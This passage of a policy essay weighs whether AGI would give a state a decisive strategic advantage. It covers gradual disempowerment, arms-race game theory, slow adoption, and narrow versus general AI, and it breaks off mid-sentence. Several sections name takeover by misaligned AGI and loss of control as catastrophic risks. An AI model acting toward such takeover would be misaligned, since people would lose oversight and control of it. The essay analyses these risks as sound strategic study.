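*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AI could endanger people even without human plotters or a disobedient AI. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without human work. If AI does the work, that reason for serving people disappears, and voting and buying also lose much of their influence.

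In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI replaced that work and nobody redistributed the profits, households would have less to spend and firms would have less reason to supply them.

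Governments would change in a similar way. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work needs them to be educated, productive and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI to the oil states that political scientists call "rentier states", which can ignore their citizens because they don't need their money. If AI also ran the police and the army, protest would lose much of its power. Culture could change too. An ideology that destroyed its followers used to die out with them, but AI could keep spreading it without any human followers.

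Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people might live well, perhaps on a basic income, but have less and less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they could no longer count on getting food, land or energy, because AI-run businesses would outbid them. The researchers think even relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources toward their own goals.

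These systems can keep one another in check, as when governments regulate companies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that their influence on one another can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Remedies may also create new problems. If the state shared out the profits from AI, people would keep an income, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them.

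People might also react too late. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Workers would therefore have little reason to object while they still had the bargaining power to do so effectively.

This argument is weakest in assuming that nobody stops the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while humans gradually lose power. Mass unemployment or a collapse in wages could interrupt that progress, because angry citizens could still vote. The comparison with oil states also leaves some room for hope. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the government has other sources of money. However, Norway still needs people to run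 its ministries and army, and a fully automated state would not. A loss of relative influence therefore seems much more plausible than absolute disempowerment.

### Why winning might not bring safety

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse of AGI that obeys its owner, preventive war, a series of shocks that ends in social collapse, and the gradual transfer of power to AI. Making AGI do what its developers intend removes only the first of these. A country that won the race and kept full control of its AGI could still suffer a coup, or its citizens could lose their influence. In a warning published by Aspen Strategy Group, Bengio likewise described "a race where everyone could lose", in which trying to beat an adversary could worsen both the dangers to democracy and the danger of losing control.

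Racing also leaves less time for safety work. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level of ability before something more capable replaces it. Tests also lose much of their value if nobody is willing to stop when they show that a system is dangerous. Laws, treaties and public debate cannot be sped up the way research can.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a state hoping to win through an intelligence explosion could lose control of its AI. The state has a decisive advantage only if it remains in control. Faster self-improvement may widen its lead, but it also makes it less likely that any human is still in charge of the AI.

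They use a simple game to show how this changes the case for racing. Two states each decide whether to race, and the numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes for one of them.

| Outcome for one state | As racers see it | With the added dangers | With doubts about the prize as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival does not | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
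| Its rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing is better whatever the rival does, even though both states would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last column. Strictly speaking this is true, but racing is still never worse. Racing and holding back give the same result if the rival holds back, and racing is better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races.

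So these numbers do not show that racing is a mistake. They would if a race between two states were worse than losing, which could be the case if the race was likely to end in extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility but leave it out of the game. They argue instead that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

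### The reply that safety requires a lead

People who favor racing can accept much of this and still want to be first. Aschenbrenner argues that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use some of it to get safety right, for instance by spending extra months on alignment during an intelligence explosion. A country that is level with its rival can't pause without falling behind, and one that is already behind can't control how carefully the leader proceeds. If somebody is going to build superintelligence anyway, it seems better for the most careful country to have time to spare.

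A related argument is that safety research needs advanced AI. Researchers learn more about controlling powerful systems when they can study them, and the systems can do some of the research. On this view, slowing down also slows the work that would make AGI safe. This is a good reason not to expect much from delay alone, but the argument doesn't apply to coups or the gradual loss of influence, which need political remedies.

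Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. It depends on China not attacking before the United States succeeded, and on Washington then being able to impose safety rules on Beijing or overthrow its government at an acceptable cost. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home. They suggest instead that countries share what they learn about alignment, since no state gains if its rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

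Time spent making AI safe also reduces the time left to achieve dominance. In Bostrom's example, a leader with a six-month head start has about six months to disable its rivals. If it uses four months to make its AI safe, it has two left. A country that wants both safety and dominance therefore needs a longer lead than either would require alone.

The reply is strongest if the leader is careful and making superintelligence safe takes little extra time. A six-month lead might be enough to save everyone if the extra work took three months. But the work might take ten years if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how little anyone understands these systems. In that case, neither country is likely to have a long enough lead, and the leader would need its rivals to stop as well.

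## The case that AGI would be a major technology but not a decisive one

People who expect a decisive advantage and people who fear a takeover by misaligned AI agree that a sufficiently capable AI would soon be powerful. Most of those who think AGI would be major but not decisive disagree. Some point to how long it takes to put any technology to use, and others to how great powers have risen in the past, how opponents behave in war, or how much still depends on human judgment. These arguments are independent, and some have held up much better than others.

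### Why capable AI might take decades to matter

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known version of the argument from slow adoption, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people build and adopt, rather than something like a separate species. The word doesn't mean minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

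*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from the laboratory to society into stages. In Narayanan's slides of the same title, language models are the invention and an AI code editor is an application. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. The last stage is wider adaptation, in which people and organisations change how they work.

Each stage has its own speed limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that people's habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while reforms of laws and institutions are much less certain. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the harm from not modernising it is obvious. They also warn against confusing release with adoption. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new model overnight, but almost a year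 after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day.

Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design and three to test, and building it in large numbers and training troops to use it takes another five. If AI cuts the design work to a week, the weapon still takes about eight years instead of ten. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on fitting ten years of progress into one, so AI would have to speed up the testing, building and training as well.

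According to a summary of their essay in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the danger from an AI depends more on its power than its intelligence, where power means control over things in the world, such as money, factories or weapons. A brilliant system that can't spend money or give orders may be less dangerous than a mediocre one in charge of missiles. Many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design, and society can choose to keep them.

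That last point is partly a recommendation, since Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". A government that expects to lose a war might ignore it and remove the limits.

They say a breakthrough in AI should not count against their view, because their view is about the speed of AI's effects. This makes the view hard to test, but they have made some predictions. When asked about 2027, they said the world would be much like it was in 2025. At the end of 2026, that prediction seems about right for most people's jobs but wrong for mathematics and AI research. They also wrote in 2025 that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. That judgment looks dated now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

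Narayanan (2026) was more guarded in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to a machine-learning conference. He said the framework was correct unless there was a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously. But he still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Ding on how great powers rise

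In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through the whole economy, rejecting the common view that they rise by dominating the newest industry. He argues that spreading a technology this way depends more on having many well-trained engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors.

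One of his main cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Germany led the world in the new chemical industry, but American firms spread machine-based manufacturing more widely, helped by broad training in mechanical engineering. Japan later led in several branches of electronics but did not overtake the United States, which used computers across more of its economy.

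Cars followed a similar pattern. A German engineer invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the most prominent early leader in cars was Ford, an American company that innovated in production. Michael Horowitz, who co-edited the RAND and Perry World House collection, and Lauren Kahn give this example in their 2025 article *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*.

Ding's theory supports Mitre's point that the second country to build AGI could still gain the most from it. Horowitz and Kahn worry that this country could be China. China is also investing in AGI, but it puts more emphasis on using the AI it already has. Its AI Plus programme aims for widespread use in particular industries by 2027, and the government wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. The United States could therefore fall behind even if it builds the best models.

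Ding's cases took decades, so they are good evidence about slow competition between economies but provide little evidence about a lead that might be decisive within months. They also don't show that the winner gains little, since the United States became the most powerful country in the world.

### War against opponents who adapt

Weisiger's argument would apply even if every army adopted AGI overnight. In war, each side tries to be unpredictable by using what game theorists call a mixed strategy, which means choosing between plans at random, in proportions that give the enemy nothing to exploit.

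Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. The attacker wins only by striking the undefended side. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker wins half the time. A superintelligent attacker does no better than a foolish one, because the coin toss has no pattern to discover.

Weisiger's main historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, and French and British forces moved into the Low Countries while the Germans advanced through the Ardennes. If the Allied generals had understood this sooner and sent those forces to the Ardennes, they could have encircled the attackers. An AGI might have recognised the German plan as the best one available, but it would still have been risky.

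The example also shows that a gamble can succeed completely, since France signed an armistice about six weeks after the invasion began. A state that always found the best gamble would sometimes lose, but it would win more often than its rivals.

Randomising protects the defender only from being outguessed. If better weapons give the attacker a 60 percent chance of winning even where there are defenders, its overall chance rises from 50 to 80 percent. If better sensors show where the defenders are, and they can't move in time, the attacker wins every time. Randomising therefore limits what an AGI could achieve through clever strategy, but not what it could achieve by inventing better weapons and sensors.

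Weisiger replies that opponents adapt to new weapons too. As drones became more important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming systems and simple nets. Anything that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target, so an army using AGI would constantly have to replace its best equipment and could fight only as fast as its factories allowed. AI well short of AGI would also provide many of the benefits of speed, so an advanced army without AGI might not be far behind. Fearon makes a similar point about nuclear forces in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that a defender can use decoys and randomisation.

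Even a complete victory on the battlefield may not achieve much politically. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, but it could not impose the kind of government it wanted. Weisiger adds that people might resist an occupier more fiercely if they suspected it of using AGI propaganda. This is a strong argument against conquest as a route to dominance, but it is less reassuring about a state that only wants to destroy its rivals' forces or AI programmes, since that state would not have to govern anyone.

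### Lindsay on judgment, contradictions and interests

Lindsay thinks that machines cannot take over the central task of command. Armed forces often describe decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Sensors can observe, automated weapons can act, and AI can predict missing information. But somebody still has to decide the goals and which values matter. Lindsay considers this judgment as much a human task as it was in the Bronze Age, and expects automated warfare to depend on people even more.

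This may be true, but AGI could still be decisive. A government could choose its aims, leave almost everything else to machines, and overpower a rival.

Lindsay also objects that the usual story about AGI contradicts itself. *Genesis*, the book by Kissinger and his co-authors, predicts that AI will determine the world's order and also destabilise it. It also predicts that leaders won't be able to trust their best intelligence, yet machines will kill with very little uncertainty. Anything follows logically from a contradiction, and Lindsay argues that people can likewise use such a story to support any prediction. But these claims don't really contradict each other. A technology can decide which country leads and also make the world more dangerous, and a weapon can be accurate even when intelligence reports are unreliable.

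Lindsay also complains that many people benefit from exaggerating what AGI will do. AI companies want investment, and defence contractors gain when officials fear that China or Russia will win. Companies that call for safety regulation may also benefit if it hinders smaller competitors. These incentives are a good reason to check their claims carefully, but they don't make the claims wrong. Some of the strongest warnings also come from people who want AGI development to stop.

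Progress since November 2025 has made Lindsay's main forecast, that AGI has almost no chance of appearing even in 2041, hard to defend. Today's systems don't meet Lindsay's strict definition of AGI, but a forecast near zero requires near certainty about the next 15 years, and AI has now solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

Lindsay's description of language models as "bullshit machines", which produce plausible text whether or not it is true, also fits current models poorly. Models now write proofs that a computer can check step by step, and sounding plausible doesn't help a proof pass. Lindsay also predicted that AI was probably in a bubble and that a crash might be near. No crash had come by December 2026, but Lindsay was looking a few years ahead, so it is too early to judge.

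### No single finish line

Horowitz and Kahn also object to the idea of a race to AGI in which the winner takes every prize. They argue that researchers don't agree on what AGI is, so nobody knows where the finish line is. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard reported that Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think AGI is not a clear threshold that anyone could act on.

Horowitz and Kahn compare AI to electricity, which had no single moment of victory. Benjamin Franklin showed in 1752 that lightning was electricity, Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799, and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s. Most homes did not get power outlets until many years later. No single inventor or company captured the world market or stopped others from innovating.

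Some of their evidence is out of date. In 2025 they pointed to the shallow reasoning of the best language models and thought it unlikely that superintelligence was imminent, which is much harder to defend at the end of 2026. But their advice to adopt AI faster doesn't depend on that evidence, because more capable models make adoption more valuable.

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once. These include model quality, computing power, the spread of their technology and standards to other countries, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others. American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10 percent, but Chinese models are catching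 up, and for many everyday tasks the gap is already small.

Kahl thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric" AI bipolarity, in which the United States and China lead in different areas. The United States might sell the most advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper models around the world and puts AI into more machines. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including those to bring AI into national security organisations and into the economy. The China analyst Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, says he is sceptical of a decisive strategic advantage but not of AI itself. He thinks the United States also needs more electricity and a stronger manufacturing base.

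A race without a clear finish line can still have a winner. Some companies become monopolies, even though there is no exact moment when they do. Kahl's description seems right for current AI. But Kahl's areas are separate partly because people with different skills work in each, and a sufficiently general AI might design chips, run robots and improve its own software. A lead in AI could then spread from one area to the next.

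### How AGI might become power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how the United States or China could turn it into wealth, power and influence. For this to work, he says, AGI must be able to do specific valuable tasks at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives. He adds that turning AGI into power might sometimes prove unworkable.

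An AGI that could fly a fighter jet better than any human pilot would add little to a country's power if cheap drones could do the same job. The drones' cost advantage might not last, however, because an AI that is too expensive this year may be cheap in two years.

Stokes names five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

- It could increase economic growth and productive capacity.
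- It could give one country more influence over the information that people around the world see.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
- It could cause large-scale harm through misalignment or loss of control.
- It could have wider political effects.

These mechanisms can also weaken a country. A country that got AGI first and lost control of it might end up worse off than its rival. Stokes describes the analysis as informed speculation, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of what will happen.

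Stokes also recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. This advice makes sense only if the United States could still catch up. Someone who thinks the first state to get AGI will quickly become unbeatable would focus far more on preventing China from getting it first. Stokes covers that possibility too, with an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene.

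### Could AGI do the work of adoption?

The main reply to this argument is that AGI could itself remove the delays in adoption. Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, redesign workplaces and build new equipment. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AGI could write the software that connects it to old systems, and train the staff or replace them. New companies could use AI from the start, so they would have nothing to reorganise.

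theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can do everything a human can, including manage other AIs. If it can, there may be no human step left to slow it down. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, makes a related objection. The effects may be gradual at first, but that doesn't show that they will remain gradual or that AI is like earlier technologies.

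Faster adoption could also make a lead grow. A RAND report describes how a country might use AI widely, earn more from it, and invest the proceeds in better AI. If this cycle widened the gap, the leader would have what the report calls a "decisive economic advantage". Ding's theory would then support the decisive-advantage position, because the country best at building AGI would also be best at spreading it.

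The reply assumes, first, that AGI can do physical work. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects full automation of labour only "as we solve robotics". Until then, people would have to build the factories and install the machines.

The case for a decisive AGI also assumes that people will let AGI do the work. A hospital can refuse to let a machine prescribe drugs, and a general can refuse to field an untested weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI doesn't remove such limits, though they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Their argument is probably stronger for civilian life than for war, when governments often set normal rules aside.

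Finally, some delays would remain however much intelligence and labour were available. Concrete has to set, and soldiers have to learn how a weapon behaves in the field. If AGI cut the design of the ten-year weapon to a week and halved the time for everything else, the weapon would still take about four years. That would be a huge improvement, but a rival six months behind would have had its own AGI for three and a half years by the time the weapon was ready.

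## Does general AI differ in kind from narrow AI?

AGI could do the work of adoption itself only if it could do something that narrow AI can't. Narrow systems already beat people at chess and at predicting protein shapes, and a state could collect many such systems. AGI differs in kind from narrow AI only if it could do something that no collection of narrow systems could do, however large. If it would only do the same things faster or more cheaply, the difference is one of degree.

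### A drone designed by AI

An army that wants a cheap drone to shoot down other drones can use a target-recognition system for one part of the task, which is labeling images with terms such as "drone" or "bird". The system may do this better than any human, but if the enemy disguises its drones as birds, people have to collect new pictures, label them and retrain it.

An AI workforce would take on the whole drone project. It would design the airframe, write the flight software, plan the tests, study the crash logs and work out how many batteries each unit needs. If tests showed that the motor overheats, a heavier motor would solve the problem but shorten the drone's range, so the army would need more launch sites and more trucks to supply them. Separate programs could do each of these calculations, but at present people have to recognize that changing the motor affects how many trucks the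 army needs. The main argument for treating AGI as different in kind is that people would no longer have to make these connections.

### What a collection of narrow systems could not do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses the electronic calculator to illustrate the argument about labour. Calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but those people could retrain for work that calculators could not do. An AI with general cognitive skills could do the new work too. Suppose the drone programme employs 1,000 people, fifty in each of twenty kinds of work. One narrow system replaces fifty of them, and twenty narrow systems replace them all, but only until the project needs a twenty-first kind of work that nobody foresaw.

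AGI could also handle problems nobody trained it for, which is much the same advantage. If the enemy introduced a new kind of radio jamming, a workforce of general AIs could study it and redesign the drone. A collection of narrow systems could respond only if it happened to include one for that kind of jamming. This looks like the strongest reason to think AGI differs in kind from narrow AI.

Ease of copying is a weaker reason to think general AI differs in kind, because narrow AI can be copied just as easily. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). If all the agents ran throughout, that comes to 880,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. Ten thousand copies of an army's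 target-recognition system could likewise check ten thousand images at once, but none could design a motor, because copying a system doesn't widen its range of abilities.

Planning over long periods is harder to judge. A scheduling program can rearrange a year of tests in seconds, but it works only with the delays and resources people have entered. It doesn't assess whether the army is testing the right things. General models have begun to do longer and less clearly defined work. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's leading model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, AI agents that each do part of the job.

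The last reason is that an AI that does AI research might improve every other ability, whereas a model that predicts protein shapes can't design its successor. But it isn't obvious that one general system has to do all of this research.

### Drexler's alternative

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that many specialised AI services could together provide everything people want from AGI, without a single general agent. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. An AGI agent, by contrast, pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited time. Drexler's example of a safe service is language translation, which could become superhuman and still only translate.

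The obvious objection is that services built for twenty kinds of work could not do a twenty-first. Drexler answers that one of the services would develop new services. If an enemy introduced a new form of jamming, this service would build a system to deal with it. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, and a network of services can have that ability even if no part of it does. Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research, which also divides into separate tasks, so services could produce an intelligence explosion without any AGI agent.

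Engineering design would work similarly. Some services would propose drone designs, others would test them, and people would choose among them. Drexler thinks human oversight would add value and need not slow basic research much, since people could guide and monitor it without taking part in every step.

This is a good argument against the need for a general agent, but most of what matters to a strategist would be the same without one. A network that can produce a new service for any task is general as a whole, even if its parts are narrow. A country with such a network could presumably design its drone about as quickly as a country with an AGI agent. The distinction matters more for safety, because a system that finishes its task and stops gives people more chances to check what it has done. But Drexler warns that such services could still empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier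 to build.

Since 2019 developers have mostly worked in the opposite direction, training one broad model and then adapting it to particular jobs. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, told Scientific American that his team chose a general-purpose system for competition mathematics because they wanted methods that "don't just work for math". But the resulting systems partly resemble Drexler's. OpenAI regards specialised tools such as simulation engines and protein databases as essential for efficiency and precision, and uses general models to connect ideas across fields. Thousands of agents with separate assignments also look a lot like a network of services.

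Drexler's claim that AGI agents offer "no compelling value" has held up less well. Companies now compete to sell agents that accept a vague goal and work on it for days, so customers evidently see some value in them. Most of these tasks still end at some point, which puts today's agents between Drexler's services and the open-ended agent he argued against.

### Narrow AI can matter more

Even if AGI differs in kind, narrow systems may have larger strategic effects. The machines that helped Britain read German messages in the Second World War did one kind of calculation. A system that could only find submarines might worry a nuclear power more than a million AI office workers would.

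In Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), M.L.R. Smith argues that AI differs from earlier military technologies because it acts directly on the thinking that produces strategy. Smith says the argument doesn't depend on any particular kind of model. It therefore distinguishes AI from tanks and missiles, but not AGI from narrower systems that armed forces already use, such as NATO's Maven.

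The submarine example supports Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's advice to watch for particular dangerous abilities rather than for AGI. But a system that finds submarines stays dangerous only until the other side learns to hide them from it, whereas a workforce of general AI systems could then start on the next problem.

### What the Remote Labor Index shows

The Remote Labor Index tests fairly directly whether one AI system can replace labour across many tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI collected 240 finished freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent gets the brief and files for a project, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is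 at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it.

| Date | Best agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

That is a rise from 6 to about 99 of 240 projects in 13 months. Better models explain only part of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, by July each agent had a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent to criticise its work.

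The failures have changed too. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues found that about 46 percent of the AI work was of poor quality, 36 percent was incomplete and 18 percent included corrupted files, with some overlap. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. By July the faults were often harder to see. Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that looked good, but close inspection showed faults in the prongs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was malformed.

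A fault like that would be serious in a drone. The army might approve a part that looks good in a picture but that no factory could make. It also can't easily rely on another AI to check the design. In a Center for AI Safety test, an AI judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent.

The projects also show that AI's abilities develop unevenly. As of July, models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly. Across the whole index, AI agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. In coding, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, so researchers can rate a model by the length of task it can complete. That measure fits this wider range of work poorly, so it would be misleading to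 say that AI can now do "a day's work" in general.

General labour isn't necessarily cheap either. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 for each project, and only 15.8 percent of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals' work. With the same budget and a 41.3 percent success rate, each acceptable result would cost about $360.

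Finally, the index leaves out much of what a weapons programme needs. It excludes physical work, projects that require teamwork or conversations with a client, and work whose results take time to appear. Even a score of 100 percent would not show that AI could manage suppliers for the drone or test it in the rain.

### What the mathematical results show

Unsolved mathematical problems are a better test of whether AI can go beyond what people have taught it, because there is no published solution to copy. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a model the company began training on August 28, 2026 had by September 21 solved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics, including Navier–Stokes.

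Two weeks later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. They included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, and a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of the company's commercial products. Narrow provers might have matched some of these results, but somebody would have had to build one for each branch of mathematics.

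The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26 illustrates both the originality and the limits of this work. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with $n$ yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to determine whether any choice of answers satisfies every condition. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed number $c$ above zero such that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps.

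The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. In OpenAI's algorithm, the main part of the exponent is proportional to $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$, which grows more slowly than $cn$ for every $c$ above zero. On large enough puzzles, the algorithm therefore needs fewer steps than the minimum set by the hypothesis. Anthropic's Claude reached the same conclusion independently. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model found the core algorithm with no human input.

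Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses (conditions). That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a puzzle. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods people already use. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, likewise reports that practical uses of the Navier–Stokes proof may be years away, if they come at all.

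Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's model solved under 10 percent of the problems it was given, which implies more than 3,300 failures. P versus NP, the most famous problem in Fortnow's field, remains open. The successes also need more human work. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts released on October 26 as raw research data that experts have yet to turn into understanding.

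The results are strong evidence that general models can do original work in many fields. They are weaker evidence that the models can do every kind of work, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, so thousands of failed attempts do little harm if one succeeds. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check a bathroom design, let alone a drone that has to work in a war. This may explain why AI can settle questions that the best mathematicians could not, while the best model still fails 59 percent of freelance projects.

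### A threshold or a steep continuum?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that narrow and general AI lie on a steep and uneven continuum. The best evidence for a threshold is the jump on the Remote Labor Index from 17.9 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 to 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. But crossing a threshold in general ability should raise most abilities together, and this update raised some scores much more than others. Anthropic reports that the score on a simulated robotics test rose from 27.6 to 64.9 percent, while the score on a broad academic exam rose only from 65.6 to 74.2 percent. Some of the smaller gains came on tests where the older model already did well and had less room to improve.

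The index can also make steady progress look sudden, because a project counts only if a client would accept it. In October 2025 nearly all the AI work fell below that standard, but its quality was already rising, since newer models tended to beat older ones when people compared their work directly.

A continuum can still have effects that look like a threshold, because moderate progress on each stage of a project can turn an AI workforce that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Suppose the drone project has ten stages, all of which must succeed, and no person fixes the mistakes. If the AI workforce completes each stage 80 percent of the time, it finishes the whole project about 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per stage, the figure rises to about 35 percent, and at 99 percent, to about 90 percent.

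This calculation assumes that failures at different stages are unrelated. A workforce that catches its own errors would do better, while a hidden fault in the first design could ruin every later stage. Still, the calculation shows how an army that needs people at every stage could suddenly need few of them, even if no model ever reaches a threshold defined as AGI. It also shows why a modest lead might matter. If one country's AI is 99 percent reliable at each stage and its rival's is 90 percent reliable, the first country completes more than twice as many projects until the rival catches up.

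## Would a small lead in AI grow, and would it last?

A lead in AI would be hard to close if the leader could use its AI to build better AI. The British statistician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

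AI can start to speed up its own development before it is better than people at everything. Current models write much of the code used to train new models, and they help to run experiments and analyse the results. But this doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and the difficulty of finding more may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

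### When the loop would speed up

Researchers describe this contest with a number called $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power, and cumulative research effort is all the research done so far.

Suppose AI does all the research, and AI that is twice as efficient does research twice as fast. To double efficiency, total research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. But the AI now works twice as fast, so each doubling takes

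$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If $r$ is above 1, progress speeds up. If it is below 1, progress slows down. The table shows how long ten doublings would take if the first took six months. Together they would make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

| $r$ | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
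|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | About 3 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 20 months | 7 years | About 27 years |

With $r$ at 1.2, the formula produces infinitely many doublings within 55 months. That is impossible, so some limit would have to end the process first, but the formula does not show when.

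Nobody knows $r$ precisely. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, gave a central estimate of 1.2 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. Values in that range are consistent with both a rapid explosion and a loop that soon fizzles out.

The main objection to the simple formula is that researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

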